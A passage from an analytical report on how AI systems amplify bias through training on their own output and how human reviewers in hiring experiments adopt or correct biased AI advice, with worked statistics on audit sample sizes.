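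Their experiments mostly fit this rule. In one, half the training pictures showed dogs, and the classifier's predictions stayed close to that share. Even when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Another used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labeled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. For activities dominated by men, the labels shifted toward men over the same rounds, so an average over all activities could have hidden the change.

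With text, the effect depended on how the model chose words. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences for 13 rounds, either picking words at random from the likelier options or searching for the most probable text. The average number of quotation marks, which they counted as a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random picking and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. Toxic language stayed level with random picking and fell by about 3 percentage points with the search, because the first model was already less toxic than its data. A loop can thus exaggerate a model's harmless errors as well as its harmful ones.

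### Ten generations of political news

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked political lean in a similar loop. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article, and the next model trained only on those versions. They repeated this for ten generations and used a separate classifier to label each article's political leaning.

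Before any of this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist, so few leaned left. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share climbed to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then leveled off. The centrist share stayed at about a third, so almost no left-leaning articles remained by then.

Models trained repeatedly on their own output also tend to lose quality, a problem known as model collapse. Rare words and ideas drop out, and the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Wang and colleagues scored each article for coherence as well as politics to test whether the political drift was just a symptom of collapse. The drift continued even when they used methods that kept the text coherent. The version of their paper published in 2025 adds simulations in which bias grows without the random sampling errors that are the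 main cause of collapse.

The researchers also searched 66 versions of the model for neurons (small processing units) whose changes tracked either the political lean or the quality of the text. The two sets of neurons were largely different. This supports the idea that lean and quality change for separate reasons, but it is only a correlation, since the researchers did not alter the neurons to see what would happen.

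The drift may be smaller in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation to make the experiment repeatable, so the model never picked its words at random. According to Taori and Hashimoto's theory, this kind of output is risky.

### Biographies of women and men

A newer experiment, in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), is closer to reference letters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it had written itself. Some of these continued the opening of a human biography, and others imitated three human examples. At the start of each round, the researchers either kept training the same model or returned to an earlier version.

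After each round, they tested how well the model could identify people's professions from real biographies. The gender gap in the table measures how much the model's accuracy differs between men and women in the same profession. After training on human biographies, the gap was 13.18 and the model scored 42.14% on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

| How the model trained | How it wrote | Gender gap after 1 round | Gender gap after 5 rounds | MMLU after 1 round | MMLU after 5 rounds |
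|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Continued human openings | 15.84 | 19.38 | 41.97% | 32.08% |
| Continuously | Imitated examples | 16.36 | 13.45 | 40.55% | 24.63% |
| From an earlier version each round | Continued human openings | 17.51 | 17.92 | 42.16% | 39.14% |
| From an earlier version each round | Imitated examples | 16.39 | 18.90 | 41.49% | 37.31% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in all four cases while MMLU scores barely moved. The later rounds are less clear. In the second row, the gap returned almost to its starting point as the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. In the third row, the gap fell from 17.40 to 14.15 in one round and rose to 18.34 in the next, so a first-round increase of 3 or 4 points could partly be noise.

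Falling perplexity, which the researchers also cite as a sign of health, is weaker evidence than it looks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and they calculated it on each round's own training data, so a lower figure may mean only that the synthetic biographies had become more predictable.

### How much does human data help?

Adding fresh human data to each round slows the drift, and Taori and Hashimoto's theory gives a limit. Suppose each training round makes a model more biased than its data by at most $\delta$, and each new batch contains $m$ human examples and $k$ from the latest model. If the data eventually settle at a bias $b$ above the original level, the model's bias is at most $b+\delta$ above it. The human examples add nothing, so at that limit

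$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$$

Solving for $b$ gives $k\delta/m$, and the model's own excess bias is then

$$b+\delta=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If each round adds at most 2 percentage points of bias, the total can't exceed 4 points when half of the new data is human, or 10 points when a fifth is. With no human data, the total has no such limit.

Human data therefore helps most when each model adds little bias of its own. In the experiment with photographs of activities, the first model added 20 percentage points to the share of women. Using half human data would cap the total increase at 40 points, but the share could rise by only 30 before reaching 100%, so the cap had no effect. The share reached 95%, hardly better than the 97% with one-fifth human data.

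In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot trained chains of image classifiers and image generators, with each model learning from the one before. Over 40 generations, classifiers that sorted colored digits lost 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy and treated the two color groups less equally. In a chain trained on celebrity faces, the smaller group disappeared from the generated images. Training on an even mix of real and synthetic data greatly slowed the decline.

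The kind of human data in the mix also matters. Wang and colleagues found that keeping real articles in the training data worked well when the articles were politically balanced. It didn't stop the drift when they all came from centrist outlets, probably because those articles had the same lean as the model. The formula also holds the bias of fresh human data constant, but that bias can grow over time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who worked with a biased network began to share its bias, so text they wrote afterward would no longer correct it independently. Filtering out biased text may not be enough either, since Liu and colleagues found that political leans can pass between models through answers to unrelated questions.

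Developers can miss the drift if they compare each model only with labels from its predecessor. When Wyllie and colleagues measured their classifiers this way, accuracy was close to 100% and there was almost no unfairness. They could see how far the chain had drifted only by comparing the classifiers with the original human labels.

### One hiring tool, about 150 employers

A bias can do more damage without growing inside a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (May 2026), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, describes 3.4 million people who submitted 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at about 150 employers. One vendor's tool assessed every application and labeled it "recommend" or "do not recommend" for the employer. The tool was predictive, not generative.

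Overall, the tool's recommendations passed the four-fifths test, but many individual positions failed it. An invented example shows how this can happen, with 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants for each job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Both together | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

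The disparities run in opposite directions and cancel out in the total, but Black applicants for finance jobs are still at a disadvantage. In the real data, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position where the tool's recommendations failed the test for their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favored group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

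These figures compare racial groups with one another, not the tool with human recruiters, so they can't establish Bommasani and colleagues' claim that such tools "increase racial bias". The ratios also don't account for differences in qualifications, so they are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than a paired audit would be.

### Rejected everywhere

Sharing a tool can also concentrate rejections on the same people. Suppose four employers each reject 70% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 24% of the people who apply to all four will be rejected by all four ($0.7^4$). If the employers follow one tool that gives each person the same verdict everywhere, the figure is 70%. Each employer accepts 30% of applicants in both cases, but with the shared tool they all accept the same people.

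Bommasani and colleagues found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would predict. The 3.4 million applicants submitted 4 million applications, so at most about 600,000 of them can have applied more than once, and the finding can concern only that minority.

Comparing the results with independent decisions can also overstate the tool's effect, because human recruiters who read the same weak résumé will often agree. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and each employer rejects 50% of them, while the other half are weak and each employer rejects 90%. The overall rejection rate is still 70%, but about 36% of people will be rejected by all four employers even without a shared tool. Some of the excess in the real data may therefore reflect differences between applicants. Only a comparison with human screening of similar applicants could show how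 much the tool added.

The racial disparities in this study are a poor guide to language models, since most of the significant gaps in recent models favored Black candidates. But the effect of sharing decisions does carry over. If many employers give the same résumé to the same language model, an applicant it underrates can't count on a fairer reading elsewhere. Employers' different instructions and the randomness in a model's answers would make its ratings less uniform than those of a fixed scoring tool. But choosing another vendor may not provide an independent assessment. The four models that Germani and Spitale tested came from different companies, yet they nearly always agreed about texts with no named source.

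## Do human reviewers correct the bias or adopt it?

They have done both, but in most experiments people shifted their judgments toward the biased advice. The main exception is a Danish recruitment agency, where recruiters contacted a more even mix of men and women than the agency's algorithm recommended. The question matters because most organizations with AI hiring tools (80% in a survey cited by the University of Washington) say they don't reject applicants without human review.

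*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads reviewers into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows incorrect advice, for example by interviewing a weak candidate the model recommended. In an error of omission, a reviewer misses something the system didn't flag, such as a strong candidate the model left out. Omissions are harder to catch because the missing candidate may never appear on the reviewer's screen.

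### Four equal candidates and three places

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 US adults screen résumés online for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked him. They also excluded scenarios affected by an error in some of the early recommendations, which left 1,526.

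Participants first chose candidates without AI. In three more scenarios, they saw AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and could ignore them. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice matched the rates at which three real embedding models favored White candidates, or reversed those rates.

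Anyone who didn't pick the unqualified candidate had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often people picked two White candidates.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favored White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people did | Poorly paid jobs: AI favored White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
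| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or neutral advice. Their choices were about as biased as the AI's when its advice was moderately biased, and only slightly less biased than the AI's when its advice was severely biased.

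The 90% figure means that White candidates got two of the three interview places in 90% of scenarios, not that they got 90% of the interviews. Each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias in well-paid jobs, the ratio was about 0.71, still below the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

The design also gave participants little reason to reject the AI's advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. Real applicants differ more, which gives reviewers reasons to disagree. And each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, which was not enough to distinguish bias from coincidence.

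### Taking a bias test first

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the rest took it afterward. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, White faces and high-status words are assigned to the same key. Faster sorting suggests a stronger mental link between the two. Some employers use such tests in unconscious bias training.

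According to the University of Washington, bias dropped 13% among people who took the test first, but the result in the paper is narrower. The preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13% for well-paid jobs, and the preference for Asian candidates fell by about the same amount for poorly paid jobs. Taking the test first significantly changed how people treated well-paid jobs relative to poorly paid ones, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

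Wilson and colleagues also do not report that the test changed how closely people followed the AI. It seems to have nudged people away from stereotypes regardless of what the AI advised. That effect would counteract an AI that repeats a stereotype but reinforce an AI that reverses it.

### People who distrusted the AI

After the experiment, some participants rated the recommendations as poor, but they had still followed them. When severely biased recommendations for well-paid jobs favored non-White candidates, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favor White candidates than they were without recommendations.

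Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severely biased advice moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched the common stereotype, with White men in well-paid jobs and other men in poorly paid ones. When the advice reversed the stereotype, it moved their choices by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily and discount it.

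This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people gave the ratings after making their choices. Someone who had just rejected the AI's picks might call them unimportant for that reason, so the low rating could be a result of resisting the advice rather than its cause.

### Professionals who took little of the advice

People who hire or lend for a living might be harder to sway. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for either a job or a loan, and saw every applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

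The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The professionals earned money based on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

The researchers randomly gave participants no AI, a "generic" AI or a "fair" one. The generic AI used all six characteristics and favored men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

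The warning made no measurable difference, since participants followed both AIs equally often. But they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time.

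Even this weak influence changed who benefited. Without AI, the professionals favored women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI.

The results for nationality were different. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair AI didn't reduce this bias, and the generic AI led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices equally strongly in all three groups, so the AI's advice added to those preferences without replacing them.

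Participants may have accepted advice they knew to be discriminatory because they were paid for picking good performers, not for treating groups equally. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

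EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim. On gender, however, the generic AI's advice created a bias against women rather than perpetuating or amplifying one, since the professionals showed no such bias without it.

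### Recruiters who could search for themselves

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, a recruiter looks for suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 of them. Since 2023, an algorithm has first suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter can choose from these, search the database, or do both. The algorithm matches job advertisements with CVs and doesn't generate text.

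The fairness measure is the selection-rate ratio, which here is the selection rate of the women in the database divided by that of the men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men are selected at the same rate.

| Group of candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.791 |
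| Contacted through searches made after reviewing the list | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who reviewed the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters chose a more balanced group than the AI did, and came closest to parity when they reviewed the list and then searched further. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the recruiters chose for each job whether to open the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The two sets of jobs may therefore differ in ways that affect the ratio. A possible sign of this is that the AI's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters opened the list, slightly better than the 0.699 for all jobs. To find out whether reviewing the list makes later searches fairer, Jobindex would have to randomly choose which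 jobs come with a list.

The later searches may also have a simpler explanation. A recruiter who has already contacted suitable men from the list has fewer of them left to find, so further searching could turn up more women even if the list didn't affect the recruiter's judgment.

Self-selection matters less when we compare the AI and the recruiters on the same jobs. For jobs where recruiters opened the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.791 for the people the recruiters contacted from the list. This is the study's best evidence that human review corrected some of the imbalance.

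It is harder to tell how much of the imbalance was unfair, because Kaya and Bogers compared the selected candidates with everyone whose CV was online, not with those qualified for each job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every recruiter treated men and women alike. But in 85% of job categories, women were also less likely than men to be contacted. The ratio was 0.87 in nursing and 1.39 in executive management, where women were more likely to be contacted.

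Jobindex hides names, photos, birth dates and gender from the recruiters, which gave them an advantage over participants in most experiments. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned some of its bias from choices recruiters made when names and photos were still visible. Part of the difference between recruiters and AI may therefore come from masking rather than better judgment.

### Advice that confirms or reverses a stereotype

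To test whether advice amplifies someone's bias, researchers need to measure the bias before giving the advice. Glickman and Sharot did this with judgments of sadness, and Allan, Azcona and colleagues did it with gender stereotypes in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025). In four experiments, 782 people looked at 24 faces and picked the character traits that seemed to fit each one. They then judged 24 new faces with advice they believed came from an AI analysis of the photographs.

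The researchers had ratings of how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so they could control the advice precisely. Some participants got stereotypical advice and others got the reverse, with masculine traits for women and feminine traits for men. In the first two experiments, the advice was a set of highlighted traits with no explanation. In the last two, it was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

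Participants stereotyped a little without advice. Stereotypical advice significantly increased this bias, which is amplification in the strict sense, and the opposite advice reversed it. Allan and colleagues then divided the bias in people's final choices by the bias in the advice:

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Stereotypical advice | Reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
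| 2 | Highlighted traits | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | Description, using the trait words where possible | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | Description in the model's own words | 51% | 40% |

They conclude that advice spreads more easily when it confirms a stereotype. The percentages alone don't show this, because they include the bias participants started with. Suppose the advice contains 10 points of bias, participants start with 1 point of stereotyping, and advice in either direction moves them by 4 points. They end up at 5 points in the stereotypical direction or 3 points in the other, so the percentages are 50% and 30% even though both kinds of advice were equally persuasive.

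Explanations seem to have increased the influence of the reversed advice in particular. Reversed advice had significantly more influence as a description in experiment 3 than as highlighted traits in experiment 2, while the influence of stereotypical advice increased little. However, the two experiments used different participants and different numbers of traits.

Descriptions built from neutral traits removed the participants' measurable bias in experiment 3, but not in experiment 4, where GPT-3.5's wording was unrestricted. Small changes in wording can therefore determine whether unbiased advice works. The experiments tested first impressions of strangers' faces, where there is no right answer and nothing is at stake, so people may have been unusually willing to accept suggestions.

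### Students writing with a biased assistant

People who write with a model can change every word, which should make it easier to keep the bias out. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, based on a biography. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral chatbot, and some with a chatbot secretly instructed to steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs. Students with a chatbot had to send it at least three messages but wrote the final text themselves.

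| Assistance | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Gap | Plans recommending a stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 points | 45.0% |
| Neutral chatbot | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 points | 39.0% |
| Biased chatbot | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 points | 71.4% |

The biased chatbot lowered the share of agentic sentences about women and left the share about men almost unchanged. Someone who checked only whether the men's plans sounded too favorable would have missed the problem. The gap was 34.3 points when the chatbot wrote plans without a student, so the students may have reduced the bias but did not remove it.

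The gap in agentic language roughly doubled compared with writing alone. With about 20 essays in each group, that 12.5-point increase has a margin of error of about 14 points, so this measure on its own doesn't establish amplification. The job recommendations are stronger evidence, because students who used the biased chatbot recommended stereotypical jobs significantly more often than students who wrote alone. The neutral chatbot's apparent improvement over unaided writing could be due to chance.

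None of the students who used either chatbot reported noticing anything unusual. Those who used the biased one rated its influence on their recommendations at 3.50 on a five-point scale, slightly below the 3.71 that users of the neutral one gave theirs.

The chatbot was deliberately made heavily biased, with a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations between men and women, compared with about 0.27 in the reference letters that ChatGPT wrote from biographies. The experiment therefore shows that people can adopt a chatbot's bias in their writing without noticing, but it does not measure how much they would adopt from an ordinary assistant. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study of students who wrote peer reviews in German with an AI assistant, which found no significant gender bias in the assistant's suggestions or the students' texts.

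Correcting biased suggestions may not be enough to keep stereotypes out of people's writing. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) gave people writing stories word suggestions that either matched stereotypes or challenged them. Stereotypes persisted even in the stories written with suggestions that challenged them, because the writers introduced their own.

### What helps reviewers correct a bias

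The five main studies gave people very different tasks and very different amounts of control.

| Study | Who took part | What they saw | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 US adults | Five résumés and the AI's picks | Which three to interview |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | Two applicants, with grades from an AI | Which one to choose |
| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters at one agency | A list of 100 candidates | Whom to contact, on or off the list |
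| Allan and colleagues | 782 people online | A face and suggested traits | Which traits to pick |
| Hossain and colleagues | 123 students | A biography and a chatbot | The whole text |

The clearest difference between Jobindex and the hiring experiments is that Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the AI's suggestions and find people the algorithm had left out. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to favor one group in every scenario, and Gaudeul and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two applicants. But control over the result is not enough to correct bias. The students could have rewritten everything, yet they started from the chatbot's ideas. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they make their own decision before seeing it.

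The evidence that expertise helps reviewers correct bias is weaker. The European professionals followed the AI's advice much less than the American volunteers did, but this left more room for their own biases. The tasks were also too different to compare the two groups directly. Among the volunteers, hiring experience made no detectable difference. Kaya and Bogers also describe experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

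The time reviewers have probably matters, although none of the five studies varied it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes research finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. At Jobindex, the ratio was higher for candidates recruiters had examined more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the list, it was 0.687 for the candidates they saw in search results, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. The ratio also varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to busy periods when recruiters have less time for each job, but they didn't measure how long recruiters spent.

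The visibility of the bias also matters. A general warning seems to do little, since the professionals knew that the generic AI could discriminate and followed it anyway. Noticing bias in the recommendations may work better. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed the bias.

An explanation from the AI doesn't necessarily make its bias easier to notice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A recruiter can quickly check whether an applicant has a nursing license, but not whether "warm" is a fair description of her. Bias between groups is even harder to check because it shows up only across many decisions. EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on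 their own performance and possible biases, but none of the five studies tested whether this helps.

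## How much can human reviewers check?

Reviewers can catch mistakes in individual outputs, but they can rarely read enough to find bias between groups. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably takes more than 3,000 careful readings, and many measured gaps are smaller. Organizations can use limited review time better if software counts outcomes and people read selected cases. Most of the new legal duties, however, concern the review of individual decisions.

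### Five hundred hours for one comparison

Group bias appears only across many outputs, so reading a few of them reveals little. Suppose a model's letters describe 55% of men as leaders but only 50% of equally qualified women. A reviewer who reads ten letters about men and ten about women will find at least as many women as men described as leaders about half the time.

The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

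$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The first $z$ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the second is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With rates of 55% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975/0.0025, or about 1,560 letters per group. At ten minutes a letter, reading the 3,120 letters needed for one model, one task and one pair of groups takes 520 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work.

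| Rates compared | Gap | Cases per group | Reading time at ten minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 384 | 128 hours |
| 55% and 50% | 5 points | 1,560 | 520 hours |
| 52% and 50% | 2 points | 9,792 | 3,264 hours |
| 51% and 50% | 1 point | 39,192 | 13,064 hours |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as much work. A 2-point gap, about the size of GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap in the paired audit, would take one reader more than a year and a half to detect.

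These figures hold only if the reader labels every letter correctly. If the reader mislabels a random 20% of the letters, the 5-point gap shrinks to 3 points in the reader's notes, and the number of letters needed rises to about 4,350 per group.

Checking combinations of groups takes more reading. Two genders and three races make six groups and 15 possible comparisons. With a standard correction for running 15 tests, each group needs about 2,840 letters, and reading all six sets takes about 2,840 hours.

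Testing for amplification takes even more work, because the reviewer needs letters about men and women written by both the model and people. To detect a 5-point difference between the model's gap and the human gap, the reviewer would have to read about 3,140 letters in each of the four sets, which would take roughly 2,090 hours in total. This may help explain why so few studies include a proper human baseline.

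### A minute per application

Employers have little time to check each application. The hiring tool that Bommasani and colleagues studied assessed 4 million applications for 1,700 postings, an average of about 2,350 per posting. A recruiter who took ten minutes on each application would need almost 400 hours per posting. One who worked on a posting for a full 40-hour week would have about a minute per application. That is only slightly longer than the 48 seconds per résumé that volunteers had in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where they followed biased recommendations.

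Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that some employers use AI agents to score and reject résumés before a person reads any.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes several public agencies where reviewers were overloaded or under pressure. In one case, Polish job centers used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

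Australia's Robodebt program, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Giving staff more time per case might not have helped much while those targets remained.

The report also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because officers would also agree with the system in 95% of cases if it were right 95% of the time and they corrected every mistake. An auditor has to know what officers did when the system was wrong.

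### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters may not notice how much they have handed over to AI. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals about their use of generative AI. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, and some said AI made no decisions or did only low-level tasks. But they also described using it to define a job's qualifications, write interview criteria and summarize what candidates said.

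Before these recruiters made a decision, a model had often shaped both the hiring criteria and the evidence about the candidate. Suppose a model writes a job description that asks for "assertive leadership" and then leaves a woman's examples of leadership out of her interview summary. A recruiter who compares the summary with the description will reject her for what looks like a good reason. To catch the problem, the recruiter would have to check the interview recording and question the job description.

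Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI. Some had been told to by their managers, and others wanted to keep up with applicants who used it. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills, which would weaken future oversight.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three they reached in other ways. They also relied on what people remembered and were willing to say. They did not observe recruiters at work or test whether the recruiters' decisions were biased.

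### Count everything, read a sample

A program can find gaps in choices and scores by counting every decision by group, without anyone having to read them. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives the example of a system that decides on salary increases, where the overseers make sure that the results stay within a set level of parity rather than analyzing individual decisions. Like the selection-rate ratio, such counts can't show whether merit explains a gap. People are more useful for answering that question and for reviewing prose, where someone has to judge what the words imply.

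A simple random sample works well for estimating how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but it is inefficient for comparing groups when one of them is small. Suppose Black women make up 6% of applicants and a reviewer has time for 1,000 cases. A random sample will contain about 60 Black women and 940 other people. If rates are near 50%, the reviewer can reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more between the two groups. Taking 500 cases from each group instead lowers that threshold to about 9 points.

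Sampling by position also matters because opposite disparities in different jobs can cancel out in the total. But each position has fewer cases, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a fair tool recommends 10% of all applicants, and 40 Black applicants apply for one job. Their selection rate will fall below 8%, the four-fifths threshold, about 42% of the time by chance alone. An auditor can reduce false alarms by combining similar jobs or several rounds of hiring, and should report a margin of error with each ratio.

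EDPS notes that reviewers usually examine sampled decisions after they have taken effect, so applicants may already have missed out on the job. People whose cases aren't in the sample get no review. The report recommends checking risky or low-confidence cases more often and using the findings to fix the system.

### Letting software do the comparison

Automated paired audits need far fewer cases, because each candidate serves as their own comparison. The number of pairs required is roughly

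$$n\approx 7.84\,\frac{q}{g^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ and $g$ is the gap to be detected. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,140 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point gap, compared with up to 9,800 unmatched cases per group. A program can also run them without a human reader if the answers are yes or no.

A paired audit, however, detects only a reaction to the signal it changes. An audit that swaps names won't reveal a bias against gaps in employment, which may affect women more than men. It also won't reveal bias in the notes or job descriptions given to the model. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently in ordinary use. Someone has to choose realistic cases and repeat the audit when the model or the prompt changes.

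A second model can read prose in place of a human reviewer. *BiasLab*, an automated audit by Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested ten models on six workplace topics in 12 languages. Each model responded to statements that favored one side, such as female over male managers, and to mirror-image statements that favored the other. With 30 rounds of each version, the audit produced 43,200 responses. A person would need 720 hours to read them at one minute each.

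GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into five categories, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. To check its sorting, the researchers had DeepSeek V3.2 sort 600 of the responses again. The two models chose the same category 96.3% of the time and agreed on the direction of the answer 99.0% of the time.

Even so, 4.92% of the responses had the wrong score. When GPT-4o-mini used a Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French label for a disagreement, the software counted it as neutral. The error occurred when the software converted labels into numbers, so near-perfect agreement between the two models could not prevent it. The researchers found and corrected the error, which could only have made the measured preferences look weaker.

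Agreement between models also doesn't prove that either is right, because they can share a bias. If a checker is 5 percentage points more likely to label the same wording "leader" when the letter is about a man, its labels will show a 5-point gap even when the wording doesn't differ. A small set of letters that people have labeled without seeing names can reveal this bias. The set should include letters about each group, since a checker can be accurate on average but inaccurate for one group.

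The audit's main result is that all ten models favored female managers and older workers. But the models were responding to general statements, so their answers don't show how they would score an individual applicant.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Many organizations plan to have people review only the cases in which a model is unsure, which focuses human time where a small change in score can alter the outcome. But the EDPS warns against assuming that systems will flag the cases they can't handle, because a system may not detect an unusual case or may have no way to hand it over to a person.

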